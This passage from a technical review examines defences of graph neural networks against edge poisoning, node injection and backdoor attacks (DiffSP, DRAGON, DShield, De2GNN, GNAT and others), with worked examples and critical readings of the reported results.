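Here $r_j$ is the distance from node i to its j-th nearest neighbour in the classifier's last hidden layer. These neighbours have the representations most similar to node i's, and they need not share an edge with it. If the three nearest are at distances 1, 2 and 4, the LID is 1.4, and if they are at 3, 3.5 and 4, it is 7.1. A node with no close neighbours therefore scores high, and Luo and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of attack.

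An edge's score is the product of its two endpoints' scores. Edges with high scores go through more denoising steps, while the others change less. After poisoning, the classifier that supplies the distances behind these scores would have learned from false edges, so the scores would be less reliable.

The second part of DiffSP keeps the result from drifting away from the given graph. At each denoising step, it tries to increase the transfer entropy:

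$$I\big(\hat{G}^{t-1}; G_{\text{adv}} \mid \hat{G}^{t}\big) = H\big(\hat{G}^{t-1} \mid \hat{G}^{t}\big) - H\big(\hat{G}^{t-1} \mid \hat{G}^{t}, G_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

$H$ measures uncertainty, $G_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked graph, and $\hat{G}^{t}$ is the reconstruction at step $t$. The difference is how much knowing the attacked graph reduces uncertainty about the next reconstruction. Luo and colleagues reason that an attack changes only a few edges and leaves the meaning of most nodes intact, so a reconstruction close to the attacked graph should keep that meaning.

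The paper acknowledges that the same guidance can bring false edges back, and argues that the guidance should change as the graph becomes cleaner. The published formula divides the guidance strength by $1 - \bar{\alpha}$, which approaches zero in the last steps. Read literally, the formula makes the guidance strongest when it is most likely to restore false edges.

In the evasion tests on Cora, DiffSP reached 75.1% accuracy under PR-BCD, against 65.1% for GNNGuard and 55.6% for an undefended GCN. When the attacker added random edges, DiffSP barely led the Soft Median, 77.6% to 77.5%. Luo and colleagues explain that many randomly added edges are plausible and mislead the denoiser.

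### How false edges enter the training data

A denoiser trained on the poisoned graph can lower its training error by reproducing the attacker's edges. On Cora, Metattack with a 25% budget greatly increased the number of edges between papers of different classes. Most edges still join papers of the same class, so a coarse model may rate the others as unusual, but a more detailed model can learn exactly which nodes have them.

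*Exploiting Self-Refining Normal Graph Structures for Robust Defense against Unsupervised Adversarial Attacks* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a second form of contamination. Many defences delete edges between nodes whose learned representations are dissimilar. But an encoder that uses the poisoned edges makes the representations of nodes joined by a false edge more alike, which is why GPR-GAE avoids GCN layers. When Feng and colleagues trained an encoder without labels on a poisoned Cora graph, the similarity scores of false and genuine edges had much the same distribution.

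The example with a false edge between nodes 1 and 5 shows why. Their features differ by 2, while those of nodes 1 and 2, which share a genuine edge, are identical. After one round of plain averaging, node 1 has the value 0.5, node 5 has −0.5, and node 2 has 1.0. The difference has fallen to 1 across the false edge and risen to 0.5 across the genuine one.

Li and colleagues published STABLE, an earlier defence based on learned representations, in 2022. As Feng and colleagues describe it, STABLE removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds new ones to weaken the effect of any false edges that remain. It needs no clean graph and performed well in some later comparisons, but its reported results vary widely. For five Nettack changes per target on Citeseer, He and colleagues report 56.0%, while a later paper, *RGDM*, reports 72.5%.

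Feng and colleagues try to remove most of the false edges before they train the encoder:

1. For each node, they sample a small surrounding subgraph with random walks that return to the node.
2. They train a model to match the node's own features with its own subgraph and not with another node's. A node that matches its surroundings badly gets a high anomaly score.
3. They add up the scores of each edge's two endpoints and delete the edges with the highest totals, which leaves a rough graph.
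4. They train the encoder on the rough graph, then test random selections of the deleted edges by putting them back. They keep a selection if it barely lowers the mutual information between the graph and its representations, a measure of how well the representations reflect the graph.

Step 2 processes the node's features separately from its neighbours' features, so a false edge can't blend them before the comparison. Step 3 can delete genuine edges between two nodes that are both under attack, and step 4 is meant to recover them. The whole procedure needs only the poisoned graph, which a defender would have.

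The main test used PGD, an untargeted attack that chooses which edges to change by their effect on the model's error. The autoencoder deletes as many edges as the attacker changed, choosing those it ranks as most anomalous. The table shows accuracy on Cora in per cent.

| Budget (share of edges) | No defence | Autoencoder | STABLE | Rough graph first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.3 | 74.6 | 73.5 | 77.3 |
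| 20% | 60.3 | 61.1 | 61.9 | 67.0 |
| 40% | 49.9 | 49.2 | 54.9 | 59.2 |

The autoencoder helped at a 5% attack budget but was slightly worse than no defence at 40%, as one would expect if it had learned to treat the attack as normal. The same pattern appeared on Citeseer but not on PubMed, so the evidence is mixed. The rough graph improved accuracy at every budget, though accuracy still fell by 18 points from the smallest budget to the largest. Feng and colleagues name their reliance on homophily as a limitation.

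### Learning to distrust some of the training edges

*RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test of contamination. Its generator combines an autoencoder with a diffusion model and trains on the poisoned graph. RGDM generates extra labelled nodes and connects them to existing nodes, but leaves the attacked edges in place.

The encoder learns a mask that keeps or drops each edge based on the features of its two endpoints, and one part of the training objective rewards the decoder for reproducing only the edges the mask keeps. Another penalty favours latent vectors with a few strong patterns, because in tests these held more information about the labels than about the attack.

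Wang and colleagues compared RGDM with DoG, an older generator that learns to reproduce every edge it is given. They used both to add training nodes for SG-GSR, a classifier with its own defence, after Metattack had changed 25% of the edges.

| Training graph for SG-GSR | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned graph alone | 77.8 | 72.7 | 87.8 | 87.2 |
| With nodes from DoG | 75.6 | 71.0 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
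| With nodes from DoG plus the edge mask | 76.6 | 72.1 | 86.3 | 85.9 |
| With nodes from RGDM | 79.1 | 75.3 | 88.8 | 88.6 |

The generator that copies every edge lowers accuracy on all four datasets, and the mask recovers about half of the loss. Most of the remaining gain comes from a decoder that reconstructs only selected connections. But the harm depends on the classifier, and even a contaminated generator can help one that has no other protection. With an undefended GCN, nodes from DoG raised accuracy on Cora from 47.5% to 59.4%, and nodes from RGDM raised it to 61.4%.

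The mask has no examples of edges known to be false. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* (2026) gets such examples from a different graph. Its method, ProGAP, attacks a clean graph with PGD, labels every edge as original or inserted, and trains a detector on these labels. It then adapts the detector to graphs from other domains. A defender against poisoning could use the detector without a clean copy of their own graph, if the real attack resembles PGD closely enough for the detector to recognise it.

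Most of these methods assume that the attacker changes only edges, and Feng and colleagues leave injection attacks to future work. Injected nodes are harder for an autoencoder to handle because they have no genuine edges to conflict with their false ones. If an injected node x has edges to nodes 1 and 2, the autoencoder with one number per node can place x at +2, with class A. It then assigns each false edge a probability of 0.98 and predicts a third, between x and node 3.

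## Finding and removing injected nodes

In the six-node example, a defender can judge the injected node x as a whole instead of scoring its edges one at a time. Every edge between x and a genuine node is false, so the defender can combine weak evidence from several edges and remove them all with one correct decision. But mistakes do more damage, because deleting a genuine node from a social network removes a member and all of that member's friendships, rather than the single friendship lost by cutting a genuine edge.

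### Combining the evidence from several edges

Suppose that injected nodes make up 1% of a graph, and that a suspicious-looking edge is three times as likely on an injected node as on a genuine one. An edge might look suspicious because its endpoints have dissimilar features. Before the defender examines any edges, the odds that a node is injected are 1 to 99. If the edges give independent evidence, each suspicious one multiplies the odds by three, so the probability after k suspicious edges is:

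$$P(\text{injected}) = \frac{3^k}{3^k + 99}$$

| Suspicious edges | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the node is injected | 3% | 8% | 45% | 88% | 96% |

An injected node with only two edges can't score above 8% on this test, so sparsely linked injected nodes are harder to find. Deleting every node with four suspicious edges would still remove more genuine nodes than injected ones. If deleting a genuine node does nine times as much harm as keeping an injected one, deletion is worthwhile only when the probability that a node is injected exceeds 90%, which takes seven suspicious edges.

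Ordinary-looking edges are evidence that a node is genuine. If 60% of the edges on injected nodes look suspicious and 20% of those on genuine nodes do, each ordinary-looking edge halves the odds that its node was injected. If 1% of all nodes are injected, a node with four suspicious edges and four ordinary ones has a 5% probability of being injected, compared with 45% if only the suspicious edges are counted. An attacker can therefore hide a few damaging edges among harmless ones, although the harmless ones use up part of the attack budget.

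### When the edges are not independent

The calculation fails if the edges all look suspicious for the same reason. A genuine newcomer with unusual interests differs from all of their friends, so a feature comparison flags all their edges as suspicious. Four suspicious edges then provide little more evidence than one, and the probability is closer to 3% than to 45%. Papers that combine two fields have the same problem in a citation network. Adding evidence that doesn't depend on the node's features, such as common neighbours or account age, makes this mistake less likely.

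Pooling can also lead the defender to the wrong node. Suppose the attacker changes node 1's class by injecting four nodes with the feature −1 and joining each of them only to node 1. Each injected node has one suspicious edge and an estimated 3% probability of being injected. Node 1 has four suspicious edges and two ordinary ones, which gives it an estimated probability of 17%. A defender who deletes the highest-scoring node would delete the victim and keep all four injected nodes. To avoid this, the defender must consider both endpoints of an edge together, since a false edge needs only one injected endpoint.

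### Measuring a node's influence on its neighbours

A defender can also measure a node's influence directly by removing the node, recomputing its neighbours' representations and comparing them with the originals. With plain averaging, a neighbour's representation changes by the difference between the removed node's feature and the average of the others, divided by the number of nodes in the original average. The table shows this test for node 1.

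| Attack | Removed node | Change in node 1's average |
|---|---|---|
| One injected node with feature −5 | The injected node | 1.50 |
| One injected node with feature −5 | Node 2 | 0.50 |
| Four injected nodes with feature −1 | One injected node | 0.14 |
| Four injected nodes with feature −1 | Node 2 | 0.19 |

The single injected node is easy to identify by its influence. When the attacker spreads the damage over four nodes, each has less influence than the genuine node 2, so a threshold on influence would flag node 2 first. The test still makes the attack harder, because a node with little influence on each neighbour also does little damage to each one.

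Genuine nodes can also strongly influence their neighbours, especially those with few edges. If two people with different interests are each other's only friend, removing either one considerably changes the other's representation. Attackers can also make injected nodes resemble genuine ones. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) does this by matching the content of the nodes and the structure of the whole graph.

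### Deleting edges at random

Another test comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which the attacker attaches a hidden pattern, called a trigger, to a few training nodes labeled with a chosen class. The trigger is often one or more injected nodes. The trained model behaves normally until the attacker attaches the trigger to another node, which it then assigns to the chosen class.

Predictions for nodes with a trigger depend heavily on the edge to that trigger. To find these nodes, the defender repeatedly deletes random edges, reclassifies every node and flags the nodes whose predictions vary most. If each run deletes half the edges, ten runs have a 99.9% chance of deleting any given edge at least once. Testing each edge in Cora separately would take more than 5,000 runs.

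The same test can reveal some ordinary injection attacks. If x has the feature −5 and edges to nodes 1 and 2, node 1 is classified as B in every run that keeps its edge to x and as A in every run that deletes it. Node 5, whose neighbours all share its class, never changes class. If there are instead four injected nodes with the feature −1, no single edge determines node 1's prediction, but it still varies. Node 1's average is positive in 34% of runs, negative in 34% and zero in the rest.

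But a stronger attack can be harder to detect this way. If the attacker connects ten injected nodes with the feature −1 to node 1, the node stays in class B in 93% of runs, because almost every random deletion leaves enough false edges in place. Predictions for some genuine nodes near the boundary between two classes will also vary. The test therefore detects fragile predictions. These are a better sign of a backdoor than of ordinary injection, because only backdoor training makes the model rely on one particular pattern.

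The flagged nodes are the ones under attack, not the injected nodes. To find the injected nodes, the defender can compare the runs that keep each edge with the runs that delete it. In the example with x at −5, the comparisons for node 1 and node 2 both point to x, and the defender can pool the two results. Other defences use random deletion differently, voting over many random subgraphs to guarantee a prediction.

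### Comparing models trained with and without labels

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DShield*, detect backdoors by training two models on the poisoned graph. One learns from the labels and the other, which is self-supervised, learns only from the features and edges. In the most common kind of backdoor attack, the attacker gives false labels to the nodes that receive the trigger. The model trained with labels places these nodes close to genuine members of the chosen class, while the self-supervised model keeps them apart. For every two nodes with the same label, DShield computes:

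$$D_{ij} = \max\big(D^{\text{self}}_{ij} - D^{\text{label}}_{ij},\ 0\big)$$

The two terms are the squared distances between nodes i and j in the two models. If the squared distance between a mislabelled node and a genuine member of the class is 1 in the model trained with labels and 6 in the self-supervised model, the entry is 5. For two genuine members with squared distances of 2 and 3, the entry is 1. For each label, a clustering algorithm then treats the largest group of nodes as normal and the rest as suspects. This step assumes that the attacker controls no more than half of the nodes with any label.

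On Cora, a backdoor attack called UGBA succeeded on 97.5% of its targets without a defence and on 1.3% with DShield. Accuracy on normal nodes fell only from 83.0% to 82.2%. Other attacks were harder to stop, and one called SBA still succeeded on 35.9% of its targets in PubMed.

DShield's detection step has limited use against ordinary injection because it examines only labelled nodes, and injected nodes usually have no label. It could detect a labelled victim, since false neighbours pull the victim's self-supervised representation away from its class while the model trained with labels pulls it back. But removing the victim would be the wrong repair, because its label is correct and the fault lies in its false neighbours. The detection step would be more useful on a platform that lets users choose their own labels, because an attacker could then label the injected nodes.

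### How DRAGON limits the effect of injected nodes

*Mitigating Emergent Robustness Degradation While Scaling Graph Learning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents DRAGON, a two-stage defence. The first stage removes edges that appear to lead to injected nodes. The second adds noise inside the GNN to reduce the effect of the false edges that remain.

The first stage is a masked autoencoder, which learns to predict hidden parts of a clean graph:

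1. Hide the edges along short random walks, with a masking rate of 70%. Hiding connected edges makes the model use a wider part of the graph to predict them.
2. Compute node representations from the remaining graph with a one-layer GCN.
3. Multiply the representations of two nodes entry by entry, and train a small neural network to distinguish hidden edges from pairs of nodes that have no edge.
4. Train a second small network to predict how many neighbours each node has.

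The defender then runs the trained autoencoder on the attacked graph and removes the edges it rejects. Because the autoencoder is first trained on a clean graph, the tests measure evasion rather than poisoning. The attacker chose the injected nodes' features with FGSM, which follows the gradient of the model's error. The table shows what the autoencoder removed from the attacked Cora graph.

| Injected nodes | False edges removed | Genuine edges removed | Ratio |
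|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 36.2% | 5.9% | 6.1 |
| 405 | 30.9% | 6.9% | 4.5 |
| 675 | 25.1% | 7.4% | 3.4 |

At least 64% of the false edges remain in the graph that Yuan and colleagues describe as nearly clean. The attacker can inject 675 nodes with up to 20 edges each, which adds up to 13,500 edges to a graph that has 5,148. False edges could therefore still outnumber genuine ones by about two to one after the removal.

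DRAGON evaluates each edge separately, but combining the scores of all of a node's edges could help identify injected nodes. In the strongest attack, injected nodes make up 20% of the graph. For a node with 20 edges, the autoencoder rejects an average of five if the node is injected and 1.5 if it is genuine. If rejections were independent, a node with five of its 20 edges rejected would have an 82% probability of being injected. A high number of edges is further evidence of injection, since genuine nodes in this graph have fewer than four on average.

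### Adding noise inside the network

DRAGON's second stage adds random noise to every node's representation before each layer uses it. The layer contains several versions of its weight matrix, called experts, each with a different amount of noise:

$$z = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(h)\, W_i\,(h + \mu_i\,\xi), \qquad \xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$

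Here h is the node's representation, $W_i$ is the weight matrix of expert i, and $\mu_i$ scales that expert's noise. A small learned network computes the weights $p_i(h)$ and selects the set T of experts to use (two of ten on Cora). Yuan and colleagues designed the selection so that clean nodes would get little noise and heavily attacked nodes would get more. With a single noise level, large amounts of noise protected against strong attacks but lowered accuracy on the clean graph.

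The noise comes from differential privacy, which limits how much an output reveals about any small part of the input. The parameters ε and δ limit how much the output probabilities can change when that part changes, and smaller values require more noise. Yuan and colleagues prove that a prediction stays the same if the expected score of the correct class exceeds the sum of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ times the next-highest expected score and $(1 + e^{\varepsilon})\delta$.

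With ε = 0.3 and δ = 0.01, for example, the correct class in a two-class problem needs an expected score above 65%. The noise would have a standard deviation of about 10, although the proof covers only changes of size 1 or less in a node's representation. That much noise would overwhelm Cora's features, which lie between −0.94 and 0.94. The proof also assumes that the whole network meets the privacy condition and sets the noise scale $\mu_i$ to 1. In the experiments, the scale starts at 0.1 or 0.3, so the proof doesn't cover the least noisy experts.

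### What the DRAGON experiments found

The experiments used a baseline graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Each table cell shows percentage accuracy on the clean graph, then under the strongest FGSM attack.

| Dataset | Injected nodes | GAT | GAT with adversarial training | DRAGON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 675 | 83.6 → 14.3 | 79.6 → 79.3 | 84.1 → 83.3 |
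| Flickr | 5,000 | 50.0 → 24.9 | 44.2 → 42.4 | 52.7 → 48.8 |
| Reddit | 15,000 | 95.8 → 93.1 | 95.4 → 95.2 | 96.2 → 95.8 |
| AMiner | 20,000 | 66.8 → 23.8 | 63.9 → 61.1 | 64.3 → 39.7 |

DRAGON lost less than one point of accuracy on Cora and Reddit, but almost 25 points on AMiner. The main results give its accuracy under attack on AMiner as 49.7%, but the ablation results and the discussion of them imply 39.7%. Yuan and colleagues attribute the weakness to AMiner having only 100 features per node, which leaves fewer features for the noise to act on. Adding adversarial training to DRAGON raised its accuracy under attack on AMiner to 62.0%.

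On Cora, under the strongest attack, the autoencoder raised DRAGON's accuracy only from 83.0% to 83.3%. Most of DRAGON's robustness came from the underlying model, which scored 75.2% with neither stage. That model already used GNNGuard's weights, which explains why it did so much better than the plain GAT. The autoencoder helped more on AMiner, where it raised accuracy from 26.5% to 39.7%.

On Flickr, DRAGON's accuracy stayed between 48.1% and 51.3% under five injection attacks. It was lowest under HAO, which keeps injected nodes similar to their neighbours. All five attacks used a GCN as a stand-in for the defended model, so they didn't exploit weaknesses specific to DRAGON.

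### Deleting, isolating or down-weighting a node

Once a defender has flagged a node, they can delete it, isolate it by cutting all its edges but keeping it in the graph, or down-weight it to reduce its effect on its neighbours. Because a GNN can treat the two directions of an edge differently, the defender can also stop the node from influencing its neighbours while still using their information to classify it.

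| Response | Effect on a real node wrongly flagged | Effect on its neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the node | It gets no prediction, and training loses its label if it has one | They lose all information from it |
| Cut all its edges | The model classifies it by its own features alone | They lose all information from it |
| Block only its outgoing information | The model still uses its neighbours' information to classify it | They lose all information from it |
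| Lower its outgoing weight | The model still uses its neighbours' information to classify it | They keep part of the information |

Deleting injected nodes requires a very accurate detector. Yuan and colleagues used CoLA, a general anomaly detector, to remove nodes from Flickr. Compared with no defence, this lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 38.2% on the clean graph and from 24.9% to 15.2% under the strongest attack. The low share of injected nodes helps explain the result. If a detector caught three quarters of the 5,000 injected nodes and wrongly flagged a quarter of Flickr's 89,250 genuine ones, it would delete about six genuine nodes for every injected one.

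Wrong deletions can also help the attacker. If x has the feature −2.5 and an edge to node 1, node 1's average is (1 + 1 + 1 − 2.5) / 4 ≈ 0.13, and the node stays in class A. If the defender mistakenly deletes node 2, the average becomes (1 + 1 − 2.5) / 3 ≈ −0.17, and node 1 changes class. In backdoor experiments by Yu and colleagues, pruning edges between dissimilar nodes in Cora raised the success rate of one attack, EBA, from 71.8% to 100%. They attribute such increases to defences removing normal nodes or edges, which gives the poisoned nodes more influence. To limit this damage, DShield first works out which class the attacker chose and restores the suspects from all other classes.

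Isolating a wrongly flagged node is less drastic than deleting it, because the node still gets a prediction. That prediction is likely to be worse than it would be with the node's edges intact, since a classifier that uses only features is much less accurate than a GCN on the clean Cora graph. If an injected node has a false label, isolation leaves that label in the training data, whereas deletion removes it.

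Down-weighting suits uncertain cases. If x has the feature −5 and the defender gives it weight w, node 1's average is (3 − 5w) / (3 + w), which stays positive as long as w is below 0.6. A node with a 45% probability of being injected could get a weight of 0.55, which is just low enough to keep node 1 in class A. A genuine node with the same score would still keep more than half of its usual weight. The attacker can overcome a fixed weight by adding more nodes or using more extreme features, so the weight has to fall as the evidence of injection grows.

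How well down-weighting works depends on the signal that sets the weights. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* (2025) describes RGCN, which represents each node as a normal distribution and gives less weight to nodes with high variance, on the assumption that their links are likely to come from an attacker. RGCN scored 11.9% on Cora under the strongest attack in the DRAGON experiments, slightly below an undefended GCN. A GAT with GNNGuard's similarity-based weights scored 79.4% under the same attack.

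Mistakes of any kind matter most for nodes with few neighbours. Wrongly removing one neighbour takes away half of the neighbour information for a node with two edges, but only 5% for a node with 20. *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses* reports that models predict less accurately for low-degree nodes, even with existing defences. A defender can therefore require stronger evidence before cutting a flagged node's edges to low-degree neighbours, although an injected node can also mislead these neighbours most easily.

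## Combining several reconstructions with attention

A rule that compares features can remove injected nodes with unusual features, and a rule based on triangles can remove those with unusual edges. A defender who doesn't know how the attacker disguised the injected nodes can reconstruct the graph with each rule and combine the two reconstructions. Ideally, the result for each node would depend mostly on the reconstruction that is more accurate around that node. Some defences try to learn this weighting with attention, while others take a plain average.

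### Merging the graphs or merging the results

*Rethinking Structure Learning for Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to use a rebuilt graph together with the original. Early fusion merges the graphs by adding or removing edges, then trains one GNN on the merged graph. Late fusion runs a GNN on each graph and merges the node representations, either in every layer or only at the end. Separation keeps several graphs during training and never merges the representations.

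Early and late fusion can produce different results from the same reconstructions. Suppose two reconstructions of the six-node graph leave out the injected node x, while a third keeps x, which has a feature of −5 and an edge to node 1. The plain averages for node 1 are then 1, 1 and −0.5.

| Method | Result for node 1 |
|---|---|
| Late fusion, mean of the three results | 0.5 |
| Early fusion, mean weight of each edge | 0.4 |
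| Early fusion, edges found in any reconstruction | −0.5 |
| Early fusion, edges found in all three | 1.0 |

Keeping every edge found in any reconstruction also keeps all the false edges, so node 1 changes class. Keeping only the edges found in all three works here, but it would remove a genuine edge if even one reconstruction had lost it. Late fusion avoids this choice but requires running a GNN on every reconstruction. It also lets the defender trust a reconstruction for some nodes and not for others, whereas early fusion discards the information about which reconstruction each edge came from.

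### Attention over neighbours and over reconstructions

Attention in a GNN usually means weights on a node's neighbours, as in a GAT or GNNGuard. According to *GNNGuard* (2020), the information that node u receives in layer k is:

$$\mathrm{Agg}\big(\{\omega^{k}_{uv}\, m^{k}_{uv} : v \in \mathcal{N}_u\}\big)$$

Here $m^{k}_{uv}$ is the message from neighbour v, and Agg is the GNN's usual way of combining messages. The coefficient $\omega^{k}_{uv}$ combines the edge's importance in the current layer with its coefficient from the previous layer. All these weights apply to edges within one graph.

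Attention over reconstructions applies to the complete results from several graphs. For M reconstructions with adjacency matrices $\hat{A}^{(1)}, \dots, \hat{A}^{(M)}$, the defender runs one GNN on each and computes a score for every node v:

$$h_v^{(m)} = \mathrm{GNN}_m\big(\hat{A}^{(m)}, X\big)_v, \qquad s_v^{(m)} = q^{\top} h_v^{(m)}$$

The vector q is learned, and $h_v^{(m)}$ is the node's representation in reconstruction m. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the final representation is a weighted sum:

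$$\alpha_v^{(m)} = \frac{\exp\big(s_v^{(m)}\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{M}\exp\big(s_v^{(k)}\big)}, \qquad z_v = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\alpha_v^{(m)}\, h_v^{(m)}$$

Many models compute the score with a small neural network instead of a single vector. The survey *Attention-based graph neural networks* (2026) calls the general technique multi-view attention. One of its examples is MV-GCN, which combines representations based on local structure, global structure and feature similarity.

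Attention over reconstructions and attention over neighbours correct different mistakes. If every reconstruction contains the same false edge, reweighting the reconstructions cannot remove its effect, but attention over neighbours might still reduce the weight of that edge. A defender can use both by running a GAT or GNNGuard on each reconstruction.

### How one high score can change the result

Suppose three reconstructions give node 1 the outputs +1, +1 and −1. A positive output means class A, which is the correct class. The table shows the result for three sets of scores.

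| Scores | Weights | Result for node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | +0.82 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.245, 0.090, 0.665 | −0.33 |
| All equal | 0.333 each | +0.33 |

With the first set of scores, attention gives the bad reconstruction only 9% of the weight. If the attack raises that reconstruction's score from 0 to 3, node 1 changes class, although two of the three reconstructions are still right. Any score above 2.31 would change the class. The attacker can influence the score because the model computes it from a representation that depends on the false edges and features.

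A plain average ignores the scores, so it would not have changed, but it gives less protection against extreme outputs. With equal weights, the bad reconstruction changes node 1's class if its output falls below −2. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, its output would have to fall below −10.1.

The defender can limit the damage by keeping all scores within a narrow range. If the highest and lowest of three scores differ by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, no reconstruction can get more than half of the weight. But the same limit also gives even the lowest-scoring reconstruction at least 20% of the weight.

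### De2GNN

De2GNN, the defence presented in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*, uses attention over two rebuilt graphs. It aims mainly to protect nodes with few neighbours, and it builds the graphs as follows:

1. Delete edges between dissimilar nodes, as in GCN-Jaccard.
2. Train a temporary GNN on the remaining graph and use it to predict every node's class.
3. For each node with at most five edges and a sufficiently confident prediction, add edges to the p nodes that the temporary GNN most confidently assigns to the same class. This completes the first graph.
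4. Build the second graph from the features alone by joining each node to the k nodes with the most similar features.

A separate GCN then processes each graph. De2GNN joins the two representations of each node, multiplies the result by a learned matrix and applies an activation function to get two scores. Softmax turns these into the weights for that node. A sigmoid activation function would confine each weight to between 27% and 73% because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, whereas ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, sets no upper limit on a score.

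The experiments used Metattack with a budget of 25% of the edges. The table shows the accuracy over all test nodes in per cent.

| Method | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.7 | 49.9 | 56.5 |
| GCN-Jaccard | 72.3 | 70.2 | 83.5 |
| GCN-SVD | 64.5 | 62.7 | 83.8 |
| De2GNN | 75.4 | 71.7 | 84.7 |

De2GNN had the highest accuracy on all three datasets, but its lead over the better of the two older defences was only 0.9 to 3.1 points. The ablation, which removes one part at a time, shows that little of that accuracy comes from combining the two graphs. These figures cover only nodes with at most five edges.

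| Version | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete De2GNN | 74.9 | 70.8 | 84.9 |
| Without deleting dissimilar edges | 62.7 | 61.5 | 73.2 |
| Without adding edges | 71.8 | 69.2 | 82.7 |
| Without the graph built from features | 74.8 | 70.1 | 83.8 |
| Concatenation instead of attention | 69.7 | 68.4 | 82.4 |

Removing the graph built from features leaves only one graph, so there is nothing to fuse. This lowers accuracy by 0.1 points on Cora, much less than the variation between runs, and by about one point on PubMed. Deleting dissimilar edges, the step taken from GCN-Jaccard, contributes 9 to 12 points.

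The last row replaces attention with concatenation, which joins the two representations into one long vector and feeds it to another neural network. Attention is clearly better, by 5.2 points on Cora. But concatenation is also worse than using the first graph alone, so on Cora attention mostly prevents the second graph from doing harm. The ablation doesn't include a plain average, which would show whether the weights need to be learned.

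The paper calls the second graph attack-agnostic because changes to the edges don't affect it, but injected nodes do affect it. If x has features similar to node 1's, step 4 may create a false edge between them without the attacker having to add one. A close copy of node 1's features would carry little false information, so the attacker would have to find features similar enough to create the edge but different enough to do damage. The experiments cover only Metattack, so they don't measure this risk.

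### GNAT

Li, Di and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Neural Networks*, combine three graphs without attention. Their defence, GNAT, only adds edges and never deletes any. Its topology graph joins each node to every node within a few steps, its feature graph joins each node to those with the most similar features, and its ego graph adds extra edges from each node to itself. A single GCN processes all three graphs, and GNAT averages the results:

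$$Z = \frac{Z_t + Z_f + Z_e}{3}$$

In the six-node example, x has a feature of −5 and edges to nodes 1 and 5. The table shows one round of plain averaging for node 1. The topology graph covers two steps, the feature graph uses the two most similar nodes, and the ego graph has ten extra edges from each node to itself.

| Graph | Node 1's neighbours | Average for node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked graph | 2, 3, x | −0.50 |
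| Topology graph | 2, 3, 4, 5, x | −0.67 |
| Feature graph | 2, 3 | 1.00 |
| Ego graph | 2, 3, x | 0.57 |
| Mean of the three new graphs | – | 0.30 |

The topology graph worsens the damage because node 1 now has a path to node 5 through x. The other two graphs compensate, so the mean keeps node 1 in class A.

Li and colleagues tested GNAT against several attacks that could change up to 10% of the edges. Under Metattack on Cora, GNAT reached 81.4% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for Pro-GNN and 72.8% for an undefended GCN. On the clean graph, it reached 85.5%, compared with 83.4% for the GCN. Polblogs has no useful features, so GNAT could not use its feature graph there, and it scored slightly lower than Pro-GNN under Metattack.

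Their ablation directly compares early and late fusion. They poisoned the graphs with PEEGA, their own attack, which needs neither labels nor access to the model. It changes edges and features to alter the node representations as much as possible. The merged graph contains every edge from the individual graphs.

| Graphs used | Cora | Citeseer | Polblogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topology graph only | 82.3 | 74.1 | 79.7 |
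| Feature graph only | 71.2 | 72.2 | – |
| Ego graph only | 76.3 | 68.1 | 73.4 |
| All available graphs, merged | 82.9 | 73.8 | 76.3 |
| All available graphs, kept apart | 83.1 | 75.3 | 82.6 |

Late fusion beat early fusion in all nine comparisons, some of which used pairs of graphs instead of all three. The difference ranged from 0.2 points with all three graphs to 7.2 points with the feature and ego graphs, both on Cora. On Citeseer and Polblogs, the merged graph was worse than the topology graph alone. Late fusion improved on the best single graph by 0.8 to 2.9 points, so a plain average can gain at least as much as De2GNN does from adding its second graph. The two ablations used different attacks and budgets, so they don't show whether averaging is better than De2GNN's way of combining graphs.

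### Weighting edges instead of reconstructions

Some defences use several graphs and attention, but not attention over reconstructions. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attack Defense in Graph Neural Networks via Multiview Learning*, present one called AARS. Its views are the given graph and copies with random changes to edges and features. The model learns from both by minimising a combined loss:

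$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}(G, Y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(G', Y)$$

G is the given graph, G′ is a changed copy, Y contains the known labels, and λ sets how much the copies count. The copies are more damaged than the given graph and train the model to tolerate damage, so they are not reconstructions. The description of AARS also starts with a "healthy" graph, which a defender against poisoning doesn't have.

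The attention in AARS filters neighbours. It scores each edge by the similarity of its endpoints, keeps the K highest-scoring edges of each node and ignores the others:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{x_i^{\top}x_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the feature vectors of the two nodes, and $d$ is the number of features. Unlike the weights in a GAT, this rule can remove a neighbour's influence completely.

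Under Metattack with a 10% budget on Cora, AARS reached 80.4% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for GNNGuard. Without the randomly changed copies, its accuracy fell to 76.0%. Yang and colleagues describe the attention mechanism as vital, but at this budget removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points, to 80.3%.

The choice of K may explain this. AARS performed best on Cora with K = 20, but nodes in Cora average about four neighbours, so the filter has nothing to remove for most nodes. The filter could matter more in a denser graph or against injected nodes with many edges, but the experiments tested changes to existing edges and features.

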